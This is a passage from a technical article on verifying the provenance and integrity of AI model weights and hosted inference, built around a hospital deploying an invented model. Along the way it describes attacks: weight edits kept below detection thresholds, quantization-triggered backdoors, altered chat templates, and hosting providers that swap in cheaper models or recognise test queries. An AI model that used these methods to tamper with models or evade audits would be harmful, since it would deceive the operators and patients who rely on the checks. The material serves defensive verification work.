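        { "name": "Alder-7B 1.0, signed release",
          "digest": { "sha256": "5be0…93c4" } },
        { "name": "16-bit GGUF conversion",
          "digest": { "sha256": "77b0…e19c" } },
        { "name": "format of each tensor",
          "digest": { "sha256": "1d4e…90a7" } },
        { "name": "importance matrix",
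          "digest": { "sha256": "b25f…3c68" } },
        { "name": "tokenizer",
          "digest": { "sha256": "e725…60bc" } },
        { "name": "chat template",
          "digest": { "sha256": "9c41…e07b" } }
      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": { "id": "third party's build server" }
    }
  }
}
```

The record needs an entry for the intermediate 16-bit file because llama.cpp quantizes that file, not the laboratory's safetensors. A verifier who doesn't check the conversion has only linked the quantized copy to another of the third party's files. The record, or a separate one for the conversion step, should also include the converter's version.

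The last two digests match those in the laboratory's manifest, so the third party is claiming that it left the template unchanged. The hospital can check this in a few seconds, without re-deriving anything, by extracting the template from the GGUF file and comparing its text with the laboratory's. This would expose the altered templates described earlier.

Few hospitals will want to rebuild a model themselves. Liu and Tsai propose that independent rebuilders do it and publish signed results in a transparency log. One honest rebuilder is enough to expose a bad copy if the record leads to a single possible result. A report of a match is weaker evidence, because a lazy or dishonest rebuilder can sign one without doing any work, so the hospital should require matches from two parties who have no connection with the publisher. It could add these rules to its policy:

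```yaml
parent:
  root_digest: "sha256 5be0…93c4"
  signer: "the laboratory's release workflow, main branch"
  status: "apply the parent's withdrawals to this copy"
quantization_record:
  signer: "the third party"
  missing_input: refuse
rebuilds:
  matches_required: 2
  any_mismatch: "refuse until explained"
template: "identical to the parent's"
```

Almost every public copy would fail this policy today. The hospital has two simpler options. It can download the 14 GB signed original, quantize it on its own server, which takes some processor time, and sign the result for internal use. Or it can ask the laboratory to publish a signed 4-bit version. Neither option involves the third party or requires rebuilders.

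Re-derivation confirms that the copy follows from the recorded inputs, but the third party chose some of those inputs. It could pick an importance matrix that favours certain weights, or a recipe that stores the safety-related parts of a model badly, and an honest rebuilder would get the same file. The source weights can also be prepared so that an honest quantization produces a harmful model. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) extended this attack to GGUF.

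### Error limits

The quantization record in Sharif's Internet-Draft is more tolerant. For each layer, it gives the digests before and after quantization, the largest error in any weight, and the mean squared error. Under the draft, developers should set a limit for each quantization method and reject copies that exceed it, but the draft proposes no numbers. Liu and Tsai cite a second version, dated 26 August 2026, so the draft did not lapse when the first version expired.

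| Input | Liu and Tsai's record | Sharif's first version |
|---|---|---|
| Source weights | digest | digest and the original signature |
| Recipe | format of every tensor | name of the method |
| Calibration data | digest of the exact file | no field |
| Environment | program version, compiler, processor type and settings | name of the program and digest of its executable |
| Tokenizer and template | included | no field of their own |

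The digest of the executable shows which program the third party used. But a verifier with a different kind of processor can't run that executable, and can't tell from its digest how to compile an equivalent one.

Error limits don't require identical bytes, so an honest copy made on another machine will pass. A damaged file or a copy of an unrelated model should fail by a wide margin. But the third party writes the error figures, so a verifier has to recompute them from both sets of weights. By then the verifier has most of what a full re-derivation needs.

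The limits also leave room for tampering, because quantization already introduces some error in every weight and an attacker can stay within that error. Suppose the possible values are 0.004 apart in the coarsest block of a layer and 0.001 apart in another. Honest rounding can produce an error of 0.002 in the coarse block. An attacker who moves a weight in the fine block to the next possible value causes an error of at most 0.0015, which doesn't affect the layer's maximum error. The mean squared error also changes little. In a layer of 4,096 × 4,096 weights with evenly spaced possible values, moving 1,000 randomly chosen weights to the second-nearest value raises it by only about 0.04%.

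Liu and Tsai tested how well a finer statistical check could tell tampering from ordinary differences between machines. In their 1.5B model, a change of compiler setting altered 0.22% of the weights in a Q4_K_M file, typically by about a hundredth of the tensor's standard deviation. Moving a code by one step changed the weight by about 20 times as much. A check that counts the larger changes could therefore detect random tampering once it affected 0.02% of the weights, if the verifier knew which two environments to compare. A verifier who had to allow for all five pairs of environments used for calibration could detect it only at 0.2% or more. Just under that level, an attacker could alter about 2 million weights unnoticed.

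Random tampering is easier to detect than targeted tampering. Liu and Tsai made tiny changes to the weights that represent a single word, keeping each change below the threshold of every statistic they had tried. The model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The method worked on two of three test prompts. An exact comparison would have caught the changes, so Liu and Tsai base their protocol on exact re-derivation and use the statistics to describe the problem.

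### Checking a sample

Re-deriving only part of a model would seem to trade some assurance for less computation. The third party would publish a Merkle root over the units of its file, such as the 256-weight groups that llama.cpp calls superblocks. The verifier would pick units at random, request them with their inclusion proofs, and quantize the corresponding source weights.

If a share p of the units is altered, one random check misses the alteration with probability 1 − p. All of k independent checks miss it with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of detection is

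1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.1%, the verifier needs 2,995 checks for a 95% chance, because (0.999)ᵏ must be no more than 0.05. That would be very little work for a large model.

The number of checks needed grows quickly as fewer units are altered. The table shows how many checks give a 95% chance of detecting the tampering in a model of one million units, if the verifier never checks the same unit twice. Avoiding repeats barely reduces the number in the first row but greatly reduces it in the last, where independent draws would require about 3 million checks.

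| Altered units in a million | Checks for 95% detection | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 2,990 | 0.3% |
| 100 | about 29,500 | 3% |
| 10 | about 259,000 | 26% |
| 1 | 950,000 | 95% |

If only one unit has been altered, the chance of finding it equals the share of the model that the verifier has checked, and no sampling method can improve on that.

A 7-billion-parameter model such as Alder-7B has about 27 million superblocks. If 100 of them are altered, Liu and Tsai's formula gives roughly 810,000 checks. Each inclusion proof has 25 digests, or 800 bytes, so the proofs alone would take up 0.65 GB, though proofs that share digests can be several times smaller. Detecting the attack on a single word would take even more checks. If the weights for one word of Alder-7B form a row of 4,096 numbers, they fill 16 superblocks, and the verifier would have to check about 4.7 million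 superblocks, or 17% of the model, for a 95% chance of checking at least one of them.

The verifier must also check the source weights. If the laboratory has signed only one digest per file, as in the manifest of Alder-7B, the verifier must download the whole 14 GB to confirm that any part of it is genuine. After that, it makes more sense to quantize all the weights than a sample. Sampling also requires exact reproducibility, as a full re-derivation does, because otherwise a mismatch may come only from rounding differences between machines.

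Sampling is still useful for finding accidental damage or a wholesale substitution, where most units differ and a few checks are enough. It is least effective against a careful, deliberate attacker. When exact re-derivation is impossible, as may be the case for quantization methods that run on GPUs, Liu and Tsai would instead use a trusted execution environment to attest which program quantized which inputs.

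### Adapters

An adapter changes a model without rewriting its weights. The most common type, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), replaces a matrix of weights W with

W′ = W + s · B · A

where A and B are small matrices that somebody has trained and s is the strength. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With 16 columns in B and 16 rows in A, the adapter adds 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. A hospital can therefore keep one copy of Alder-7B and a separate small adapter for each department.

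An operator can verify the base model and the adapter separately and still run the wrong combination. A validly signed adapter for radiology reports might have been trained on version 1.0 of Alder-7B, and would then give unpredictable results on version 1.1. The adapter also behaves differently at twice the strength, and changing the strength in a start-up command doesn't change any file. Spoczynski and Melara write that a check has to cover both the base model and the adapter while preserving the cryptographic link between them. They add that current attestation systems can't attest to models, adapters and prompt templates that a server combines at runtime.

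A composition record can supply that link. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* describes a similar arrangement for multi-file datasets, in which one top-level credential includes each file as an ingredient. For a model with two adapters, the record has to describe the calculation as well as the ingredients. The example record here is invented.

```yaml
name: "Alder-7B radiology, hospital build 3"
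base: "sha256 5be0…93c4"
adapters:            # applied in this order
  - digest: "sha256 a04c…7be2"
    purpose: "radiology vocabulary"
    strength: 1.0
  - digest: "sha256 38d9…c1f5"
    purpose: "hospital report style"
    strength: 0.5
method: "add both to the 16-bit base, no rounding in between"
number_format: "16-bit result, 32-bit arithmetic"
then: "none"         # for example, quantization
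tokenizer: "sha256 e725…60bc"
chat_template: "sha256 9c41…e07b"
result: "combined in memory, no file"
```

Each adapter digest should be the root digest of that adapter's manifest, so that it also covers the configuration file listing the matrices the adapter changes. The adapter's producer should include the root digest of the intended base in its own signed record, and the hospital's software should refuse any combination whose base has a different root digest. This check catches the mix-up between versions 1.0 and 1.1 before anyone reads a report.

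The hospital signs the composition record because it alone chose this combination. The laboratory and the two adapter producers have already signed their parts. Spoczynski and Melara worry that checking signatures from dozens of parties becomes a bottleneck, and they describe combinatorial growth, but their own formula is linear. Checking a signature also takes far less time than hashing several gigabytes of weights. Keeping track of whom to trust is likely to be more work than the calculations.

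### Merges

Merging combines the weights of two or more models with the same structure into one new set. The result is an ordinary model file with its own digest, so an operator can verify it more easily than weights combined in memory. To re-derive the file, a verifier needs the digest of every parent model and the exact calculation.

The order can matter even for plain averages. Suppose one weight is 0.2 in model A, 0.4 in model B and 1.0 in model C. Averaging A with B gives 0.3, and averaging that with C gives 0.65. Averaging B with C first gives 0.7, and averaging that with A gives 0.45. The description "merged A, B and C by averaging in pairs" is true of both merges.

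Rounding between steps has a similar effect. Suppose a weight is 0.30, two adapters each add 0.04, and the storage format can hold only multiples of 0.1. Adding both adapters gives 0.38, which rounds to 0.4, but rounding after each addition gives 0.3 both times, so the adapters have no effect on that weight. A record that lists the parts but doesn't say when the quantization happened is consistent with either result.

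The record should therefore include:

- the root digest of every parent, in order
- the method, and each parent's share in the result, by layer if the shares differ
- the random seed, if the method discards some changes at random
- the number format at each step, and the program and its version
- which parent supplied the tokenizer, template and configuration, or the digests of new ones

The last point is easy to miss because merging weights produces none of these files. Two parent models may use different chat templates, and the person who merges them has to choose one.

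Each parent may also be a merge, in which case the verifier follows the digests back until it reaches a model that a producer trained and signed, or one whose record lists no parents. An unsigned ancestor breaks the chain at that point, although everything after it may still be re-derivable. An operator can treat the oldest model it can verify as the source and record that this model's history is unknown.

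An altered model doesn't always inherit its parents' faults or strengths. If the laboratory withdraws Alder-7B 1.0 because it recommends dangerous doses, a merge that contains half of it may or may not recommend them too. The hospital should stop using the merge until someone has tested it. It also can't assume that the merge would match the original's 71% score on the medical test.

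## Showing which model is running

Suppose the hospital in the running example stops running Alder-7B on its own servers and pays a hosting company to run it instead. The hospital's software sends prompts to the company's API and receives text back. The company may verify the laboratory's signature every time it loads the model, but the hospital sees neither the files nor the result of the check. The company could also verify Alder-7B and then answer with a different model.

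A provider can save money by not running the full advertised model on every request. In *FlashProve-Next*, a design for proving API answers, Song (2026) lists several ways to do this. The provider can send requests to a smaller model when it is busy, store the weights with fewer bits, drop the early part of a long conversation, or reuse its answer to a similar question. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) notes that a dishonest provider can also substitute only some answers at random, or recognise test questions and answer those with the real model.

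Complete evidence would have to connect the weights (root digest 5be0…93c4), the configuration, the request and its answer. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) tested proofs for reward models, which score other models' answers. An ordinary proof, which covered the calculation but not its context, stayed valid after six kinds of substitution in the fields that describe the service. The paper's own format rejected all six. Its request identifier includes digests of the prompt and response and a nonce (a number used only once), so a provider can't attach an old score to a new request.

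### Remote attestation, step by step

In remote attestation, a distant machine's hardware signs a statement of which software it has loaded. Duddu and colleagues used this to back claims about training. For answers from a large model, the protection has to cover the GPU too. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe the usual combination. Intel's TDX isolates a virtual machine from the staff and software of the company that owns the server, and NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends the protection to the GPU. For Alder-7B, the procedure could look like this:

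1. The company starts the protected virtual machine. The processor hashes the software it loads, which gives the measurement.
2. The GPU starts in confidential mode and produces its own signed report. It releases the keys for its encrypted link to the processor only after its attestation has passed.
3. The program in the virtual machine hashes Alder-7B's files and stops unless the root digest is 5be0…93c4. It also generates a key pair and keeps the private key inside.
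4. The hospital sends a nonce. The hardware signs a "quote" containing the measurement, the nonce and a digest of the program's public key.
5. The hospital traces the signatures to Intel and NVIDIA, compares the measurement with the one published for that program, and compares the root digest with the laboratory's signed profile.
6. The hospital accepts only answers signed with the program's key.

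Step 3 is the easiest to leave out. The measurement covers the software at launch, but the program usually loads the weights from a disk later. If it loads any model it finds, the quote is the same for Alder-7B and for a model a tenth of its size. The measured software therefore has to include the expected digest, or the program has to put the digest it computed into the signed statement. The same applies to the configuration hash.

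The nonce prevents the company from replaying an old quote, and the key prevents it from showing a quote from an honest machine while a different machine answers.

The published measurement is useful only if someone other than the company has read the program's source code, built it, and obtained the same value. Otherwise the hospital is comparing one number from the company with another.

### What can go wrong with the hardware

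Attestation replaces trust in the hosting company with trust in the chip makers. Song objects that the user then depends on the manufacturer's root keys, its firmware, and the chip's resistance to side channels, which leak information through timing or power use. The method also requires particular GPUs and doesn't cover Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

A stolen attestation key is the most damaging failure, because the thief can sign quotes for software that never ran on protected hardware. A firmware flaw can break the isolation while the quotes still look normal, so the hospital should require a minimum firmware version and check for revoked keys. A flaw in the measured program could also let an attacker take it over with a malformed request, without changing the measurement.

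According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, NVIDIA's threat model for the H100 excludes sophisticated physical attacks. But the hosting company, which the hospital wants to check, keeps the server in its own building. Attestation therefore protects better against a dishonest employee with remote access than against a determined company.

Weak settings can also undermine a valid quote. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, ran their tests with Secure Boot off, so they do not claim that the set-up was completely secure. Asad and Grunseid needed the GPU's debug mode for some of their timings. Both settings are reasonable in an experiment, but the hospital's policy should refuse a server that uses either.

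### What confidential mode costs

| Test | Hardware | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, tuned software | one B200 | under 1% of throughput |
| The same, 229-billion-parameter model | four B200s | about 1.5% |
| The same model | eight B200s | about 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid, standard software | one B200 | 35% to 39% |
| Wang and colleagues, Mistral-7B | one H100 | 15% of throughput, 22% longer wait for the first token |
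| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-30B-A3B | one H100 | 17% of throughput, 28% longer wait |

Wang and colleagues report throughput losses of 17.7% and 21.1%, but they divide the drop by throughput in confidential mode. Relative to ordinary operation, the losses are 15.0% and 17.5%. Their percentages measure the extra capacity a provider would have to buy to serve the same number of users. The larger model stopped gaining throughput at 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode, compared with about 40 in ordinary operation.

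Asad and Grunseid traced most of the single-GPU slowdown to the encrypted channel through which the processor sends work to the GPU. Each submission took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. In a synthetic test, producing the next token took about 181 submissions, and confidential mode raised the time from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When the program recorded the whole step in advance and submitted it as one unit, confidential mode raised the time only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds. The extra 12 microseconds per submission, which the researchers call a minimum, account for only about 2.2 of the 3.7 milliseconds added in the slow case.

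Both work for Confidential.ai, so they have a stake in the results, but they compared the two modes on the same machine and published the bad configurations along with the good. They did not measure attestation itself. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that its attestation layer added nothing to inference time on a machine already in confidential mode. On the H200 GPU, the overhead of confidential mode itself shrank as inputs and batches grew.

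### Signed answers

A provider can sign its answers without any special hardware. In the first version of Sharif's Internet-Draft, the deployment attestation links an inference key to one running copy of a model. The attestation also has a field for a hardware quote.

The server then signs a small record for each answer and sends the signature in the headers of its reply. If the answer arrives word by word, the signature comes at the end. The example record below, for an answer from Alder-7B, uses invented values and replaces the draft's digest of the tensors with the model's root digest.

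```json
{
  "model_id": "Alder-7B",
  "model_version": "1.0",
  "weight_hash": "5be0…93c4",
  "deployment_id": "host-03",
  "key_id": "alder-host-03-october",
  "request_hash": "e19a…04d7",
  "output_hash": "70fc…b2e8",
  "nonce": "b7d2…118c",
  "timestamp": 1791360000,
  "sequence_number": 847
}
```

A valid signature shows the hospital that the holder of the key signed this record, but not that Alder-7B produced the answer. The signing program may copy 5be0…93c4 from a settings file. If the company switches to a smaller model without updating that file, every signature still verifies. Keeping the key in a hardware security module prevents theft, but the module will still sign a false record. Song points out that a signed receipt comes from the party whose cheating the user wants to detect.

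Signed answers are still useful in a dispute. They show whether an intermediary changed the text, and the company can't later deny what it sent. If other evidence shows that the company used a different model than the one it named, the hospital has a signed record of the false claim.

The hardware field could tie the key to the weights, but Sharif doesn't require the quote to contain the inference key or the weights digest, and neither of the draft's two verification procedures involves checking the quote. A company could therefore fill the field with a genuine quote from an idle server. To prevent this, the measured program would have to generate the key itself and sign only answers from weights it has hashed and loaded, as in the procedure above.

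The draft requires the user to rebuild the signed record from the reply, but the headers don't include the deployment identifier or the model version. It doesn't define a canonical form for the record either, so two correct programs could get different results when checking the same signature.

### Proofs of inference

With a cryptographic proof, the hospital doesn't have to trust the company or the chip makers. The company publishes a commitment to the weights, such as a Merkle root, and sends each answer with a proof that the committed weights produced it.

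Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices. Suppose the company claims that

A = (1 2; 3 4), B = (5 6; 7 8), and A · B = (19 22; 43 51)

where a semicolon separates the rows. The hospital picks a random vector, say r = (2, 3). It computes B · r = (28, 38) and then A · (B · r) = (104, 236). Multiplying the claimed product by r gives (104, 239), so the product is wrong (the 51 should be 50). A wrong product passes for only a few choices of r. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the ordinary method of multiplying them takes 69 billion multiplications, and this check takes 50 million.

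The hospital can't run this check because it doesn't have the weights in B, so proof systems use a related method called sumcheck, which reduces the claims about a calculation to a few numbers. One of them is the value, at a random point, of a polynomial that encodes the weights. The company supplies this value and shows that it agrees with the commitment. The random choices come from a hash of the company's earlier messages, so the company can't pick convenient ones.

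Ordinary inference, like quantization, rounds differently on different machines. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) therefore converts a model to an integer version in which the inputs determine every rounding and sampling decision. The provider has to serve this version. On a standard text, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token as the 16-bit original at 86.3% of positions, and its perplexity was 8.3% higher. The integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two benchmarks.

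| System | Model | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 19 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 16,384 tokens | 398 s | not listed |
| VRMaaS | reward models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, 128 to 1,024 tokens | 49.8 to 206.1 s | 1.94 to 5.11 s |
| zkLLM, an older system | Llama-2-7B | 388.3 s | 2.36 s |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B, 153 random samples | 450.2 s | about 0.01 s |

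Sable ran on a single GPU. Making a proof took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. The proofs are 106 to 477 MiB, so they suit an auditor better than a hospital that wants a proof with every answer. Each proof also leaks a little about the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal a secret model, though this doesn't matter for an open model such as Alder-7B.

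Solberg also describes a competing system, Anthropic's FlashProve, which hides the weights and handles a much larger model, Llama 4 Maverick. The model has 400.7 billion parameters and uses 16.15 billion of them for each token. One H100 proves passages of 1,024 tokens in batches of 24 at about 111 tokens per second, so a batch takes nearly four minutes. By default a proof checks only one token, and the system doesn't check random sampling. If the provider cuts an answer short, the proof is valid for the shorter answer.

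VRMaaS's proofs start after the program has turned the text into numbers, so they wouldn't reveal the altered tokenizer that swapped "increase" and "reduce".

A proof also shows only that some weights matching the commitment produced the answer, as *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) explains. The hospital still has to know that the commitment is to Alder-7B's weights. With Sable, anyone can repeat the conversion from the published weights and recompute the commitment. The laboratory or an independent rebuilder could then sign a record linking the commitment to 5be0…93c4, as with a quantized copy.

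### Proving only a sample

Song leaves the provider's ordinary floating-point software unchanged and proves only random parts of the calculation, within limits that allow for honest rounding. If a share σ of the work is bad, k samples all miss it with probability (1 − σ)ᵏ, as with samples of a quantized file. A dishonest provider can discard an unlucky proof and try again, so the design guards against 2⁶⁴ attempts. For σ = 0.5, 105 samples keep the provider's overall chance of cheating successfully below 2⁻⁴⁰, because 2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹. The design samples three kinds of work separately, so it needs 315 samples in total, or 2,073 to catch cheating on 10% of the work.

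At the default setting, the guarantee doesn't cover a provider that replaces just under half of the generated tokens in every answer. Song argues that real attempts to save money are coarser, since sending a whole request to a cheaper model makes nearly all of the work bad. That is plausible for a company that cuts costs in the simplest way, but one that designs its cheating around the threshold would still fall outside the guarantee. The version that proved Qwen3-0.6B also still lacks a complete demonstration that its proofs reveal nothing secret.

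In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) accept a weaker guarantee in exchange for speed. The provider commits to all the intermediate values of the calculation and reveals only those along a path through the network. Committing to the values for Llama-2-7B took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388.3 seconds for a full proof with zkLLM. *TensorCommitments* (2026), another commitment-based scheme, added about 1% to inference time on a 13-billion-parameter model.

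### Testing the answers

If the provider won't cooperate, a user can compare its answers with those from a copy of the advertised model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) recommends prompts that look like ordinary traffic, so that the provider can't recognize the test. The comparison is harder because honest providers use different temperatures, repetition penalties and system prompts, usually without disclosing them.

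Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, allow for these differences. They run each answer through their own copy of the advertised model and give it the score

z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)

The sums are over the tokens of the answer. For each token, s measures how unlikely the token was under the model, H is the expected value of s, and σ² is the variance of s. An answer the model wrote usually scores near 0. The test first finds the temperature at which the scores of all the answers add up to about zero, which removes most shifts that affect the whole batch. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. To set the alarm threshold, Mei and colleagues simulated honest providers in 16 to 19 configurations.

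They tried the method on 26 ordinary endpoints (addresses where a provider offers a model) for Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. With 200 requests, no endpoint had false alarms in more than 6.9% of audits. The table gives the chance of detecting a provider that replaces 10% of Qwen3.8-27B's answers.

| Substitute | Answers up to 30 tokens | Answers up to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 100% | 100% |
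| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| The same release, from the developer's platform | 42% | 0% |

With short answers, the alarm requires at least 8 unusual answers out of 200. If a provider uses a substitute model for 10% of answers, about 20 of the 200 come from the substitute, and too few of those may be unusual to trigger the alarm if the two models are close relatives. Six independent monthly audits, each with a 33% chance of detecting the substitution, would have a 91% chance of catching it at least once. But at the honest endpoint with the most false alarms on short answers, 3.5% per audit, the chance of at least one false alarm would rise to 19% over six audits.

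The method is poor at detecting quantization, because Mei and colleagues count 8-bit and 4-bit weights among the legitimate configurations. It flagged three Qwen endpoints with 4-bit weights in at most 0.3% of audits. If the company sold the third party's compressed Alder-7B as the original, this test would probably not reveal it. The test also needs the weights of the advertised model, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model. Its results apply only to a batch of answers, not to individual ones.

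### Choosing between them

| | Remote attestation | Proof of inference | Statistical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it shows | a known program ran and, if the program checks them, loaded these weights and settings | the committed weights produced this answer | a batch of answers is unusual for the named model |
| Whom the user must trust | the chip makers, the reviewers of the program, and anyone with physical access | the proof system, and whoever linked the commitment to the model | the tester, who has to avoid being recognised |
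| Cost | about 1% to 17% of throughput in the tests above, if tuned on the B200 | 41 to 50 times the inference time with Sable | less than $0.16 and 2 to 8 minutes of GPU time for 200 requests |

Attestation is currently the most practical choice for a hospital that needs evidence with every answer. noze describes it as available now, within the limits the vendor declares. Commercial proofs are harder to assess. After the launch of one such product, Attestable, noze found that as of 12 August outsiders could not rerun the published benchmarks, and could not review the product's security because no proof system had been declared.

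A provider's "verified" inference may cover much less than the hospital needs. Before signing a contract, the hospital should ask for the source code of the measured program, instructions for reproducing its measurement, and a sample quote that includes the hospital's own nonce. It should also ask where the quote or the measured code contains Alder-7B's root digest and the configuration hash. If the provider can't show where they are, the quote identifies a server program but not the model.

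## Handling models that have no valid profile

Suppose the third party that compressed the invented model Alder-7B never signed the compressed copy. The hospital's policy fails closed, so its software refuses the file. The staff still want the model because it fits on their hardware and did well in a trial. Whether they should make an exception depends partly on why the check failed.

### What each failure implies

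| Case | What the operator still knows | What it implies about tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Never signed | only what the files themselves reveal | very little, unless this producer normally signs |
| Signed by an unknown party | somebody vouched for exactly these files | nothing either way, since a forger can sign too |
| Expired status | the files are still the ones the producer signed | nothing, but a withdrawal may have gone unnoticed |
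| Digest mismatch | the files differ from the signed ones | something changed them, perhaps harmlessly |
| Signed parent, unsigned derivative | what the parent's files were | nothing, because the parent's signature doesn't cover the new files |

A missing signature gives the hospital more reason for suspicion when more honest publishers sign. In an invented example, one in 1,000 copies on a hub contains a harmful change, and nobody who makes such a change signs the result. If 5% of the honest copies have signatures, an unsigned copy has a 0.105% chance of being harmful, hardly more than the 0.1% for any copy. If 99% of the honest copies have signatures, the chance rises to 9%.

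The same reasoning works for a single producer. NVIDIA says it signs every model it packages as a NIM microservice, so a NIM model without a signature should worry an operator. An unsigned model from a hobbyist who has never signed anything is unremarkable.

There are no reliable figures for public hubs as a whole. Help Net Security reports only that many repositories offer limited cryptographic assurance of a model's origin. Liu and Tsai's figure of zero out of 198 is for complete build records, and signatures could be much more common. Counting the signature files on a hub would overstate the protection, because the count would include signatures from strangers and signatures that no longer match the files.

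If a stranger has signed the model, the hospital can record that identity and require the same one for the next version. This stops a different party from taking over the model's name later. But if the first signer was a forger, the hospital will keep accepting the forger's updates.

When a model's digest doesn't match its manifest, downloading the model from another source often shows why. If the new copy matches the manifest, something damaged or altered the old one in transit or in storage. If both copies have the same wrong digest, random damage almost certainly didn't cause the mismatch, because two accidents wouldn't produce identical files. Either the producer changed the file without signing again, or somebody replaced it at a point that both sources share.

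### Identify the model, then test it

*Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) introduced joint guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA for companies that run open-weight models themselves. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, the guidance advises companies to "establish provenance before behavior", which means using a signature to confirm that a file is the one originally published, and only then testing what the model does. If a model has no signature, they should record its integrity as an open risk.

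This order is sensible because a test result applies only to the files tested. Even with an unsigned model, a hospital can follow half of the advice by hashing the files before the first test and storing the digest with the results. If the hub's copy later changes, the hospital will know the results don't apply to the new one.

In December NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of tools built on the same list of risks. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* describes tools for evaluating models and training them further to reduce any risks found. These tools help with testing, but a company still has to establish by other means where the model came from.

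Recording a risk doesn't settle whether to run the model. For that, the operator has four options.

| Choice | What speaks for it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | removes the risk, and costs little if a signed alternative exists | staff may run the model anyway, out of sight |
| Isolate with fewer permissions | allows research and trials | a wrong answer can still mislead whoever reads it |
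| Accept and record the risk | quick, and proportionate when little is at stake | the record is useless if nobody rereads it |
| Review and re-sign internally | protects every later copy inside the organisation | the model's earlier history is still unknown |

The hospital should refuse a model with an unexplained mismatch, because it can get the signed files instead. It has almost as good a reason to refuse the compressed Alder-7B, since it could quantize the signed original itself.

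Isolation works best against malicious code and leaks. The hospital can run the model without network access, outside tools or patient records, and under an account that can read only the model's directory. It should also accept only file formats that can't run code when loaded. F5 Labs, a security research group that Help Net Security quotes, warns against treating a model hub's scans as a guarantee of safety. Isolation and a safe file format wouldn't stop the model from recommending a wrong dose in a draft letter, so a clinician has to read the drafts.

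An operator that accepts the risk may also be taking on legal liability. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's note, points out that companies hosting open-weight models may have no indemnity from the provider for harmful, inaccurate or discriminatory output. It recommends human review, documentation and technical safeguards. Nobody is likely to notify the hospital of a fault, so it has to watch for news itself. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend monitoring the repositories that distribute a model, as well as new variants and newly reported vulnerabilities, and using controls that a company can update faster than the weights, such as input and output filters.

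The hospital's record of an accepted risk might look like this, with invented values.

```yaml
model: "Alder-7B Q4_K_M, third party's copy"
digest: "sha256 c83a…26d1"
downloaded: "3 September 2026, from the hub"
missing: ["publisher's signature", "quantization record"]
checked: "template identical to the signed original's"
not_known: "whether the weights come only from Alder-7B 1.0"
permitted_use: "draft letters that a clinician reads"
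forbidden: ["network access", "outside tools", "dosing advice"]
watch: "the hub page and the laboratory's status file, weekly"
owner: "head of clinical computing"
expires: "3 December 2026"
close_when: "the hospital has its own copy of the signed original"
```

The expiry date and the closing condition keep the exception from becoming permanent. The digest is equally important, because without it the exception would cover whatever file had that name in November.

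### What an internal signature fixes

If several departments want to use the unsigned copy, the hospital can review it once and sign it with its own key. Its servers can then run the same checks on this model as on any other, and will detect a mismatch if anyone later edits the chat template or swaps the weights on the hospital's storage.

The signature gives no information about the model's history before signing. If someone added a backdoor in August and the hospital signed the file on 17 September, the signed file contains the backdoor. Removing it later would change the file and make it fail the signature check.

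The hospital should compute the digest when it downloads the file, review exactly those bytes, and then sign the same digest. If it computes the digest only after a two-week review, somebody could replace the file during the review and the digest would not reveal the change.

A review can find some problems. VPN Central's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware* describes how Microsoft examines prominent models for malware, backdoors and tampering. A hospital can check the file formats, read the template and compare it with the signed original's, and run its own medical tests, but it can't read billions of weights.

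The main danger of internal signing is that people forget what the signature meant. A year later, the hospital's software reports "Verification succeeded" for this copy just as it does for a model the laboratory signed. The signed statement should therefore say that the hospital reviewed a file of unknown origin, and the policy should list the hospital's review key separately from producers' keys. This copy will then remain barred from uses that require the producer's signature, such as dosing advice.

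Another reason for the hospital to keep the original digest is that the third party may start signing its files next year. If its signed manifest contains c83a…26d1, the hospital will know that it has had the publisher's genuine file all along.

### Estimating a model's family from its weights

When a model has no records, its weights still contain evidence of its ancestry. Fine-tuning and quantization change the weights but leave much of their pattern intact, while training runs that start from different random numbers end with different patterns.

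Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, a free program described by Help Net Security, compares two models in two stages. It first checks only configuration and other structural metadata, which takes milliseconds and is enough to decide many cases. If the result is ambiguous, the kit loads the weights and computes five signals.

| Signal | What the kit compares |
|---|---|
| Embedding anchor similarity | the geometric relations between the vectors that represent tokens |
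| Embedding norm distribution | the lengths of those vectors, which reflect word frequencies in the training data |
| Norm layer fingerprint | the small normalization layers, which fine-tuning barely changes |
| Layer energy profile | how the size of the weights varies from the first layer to the last |
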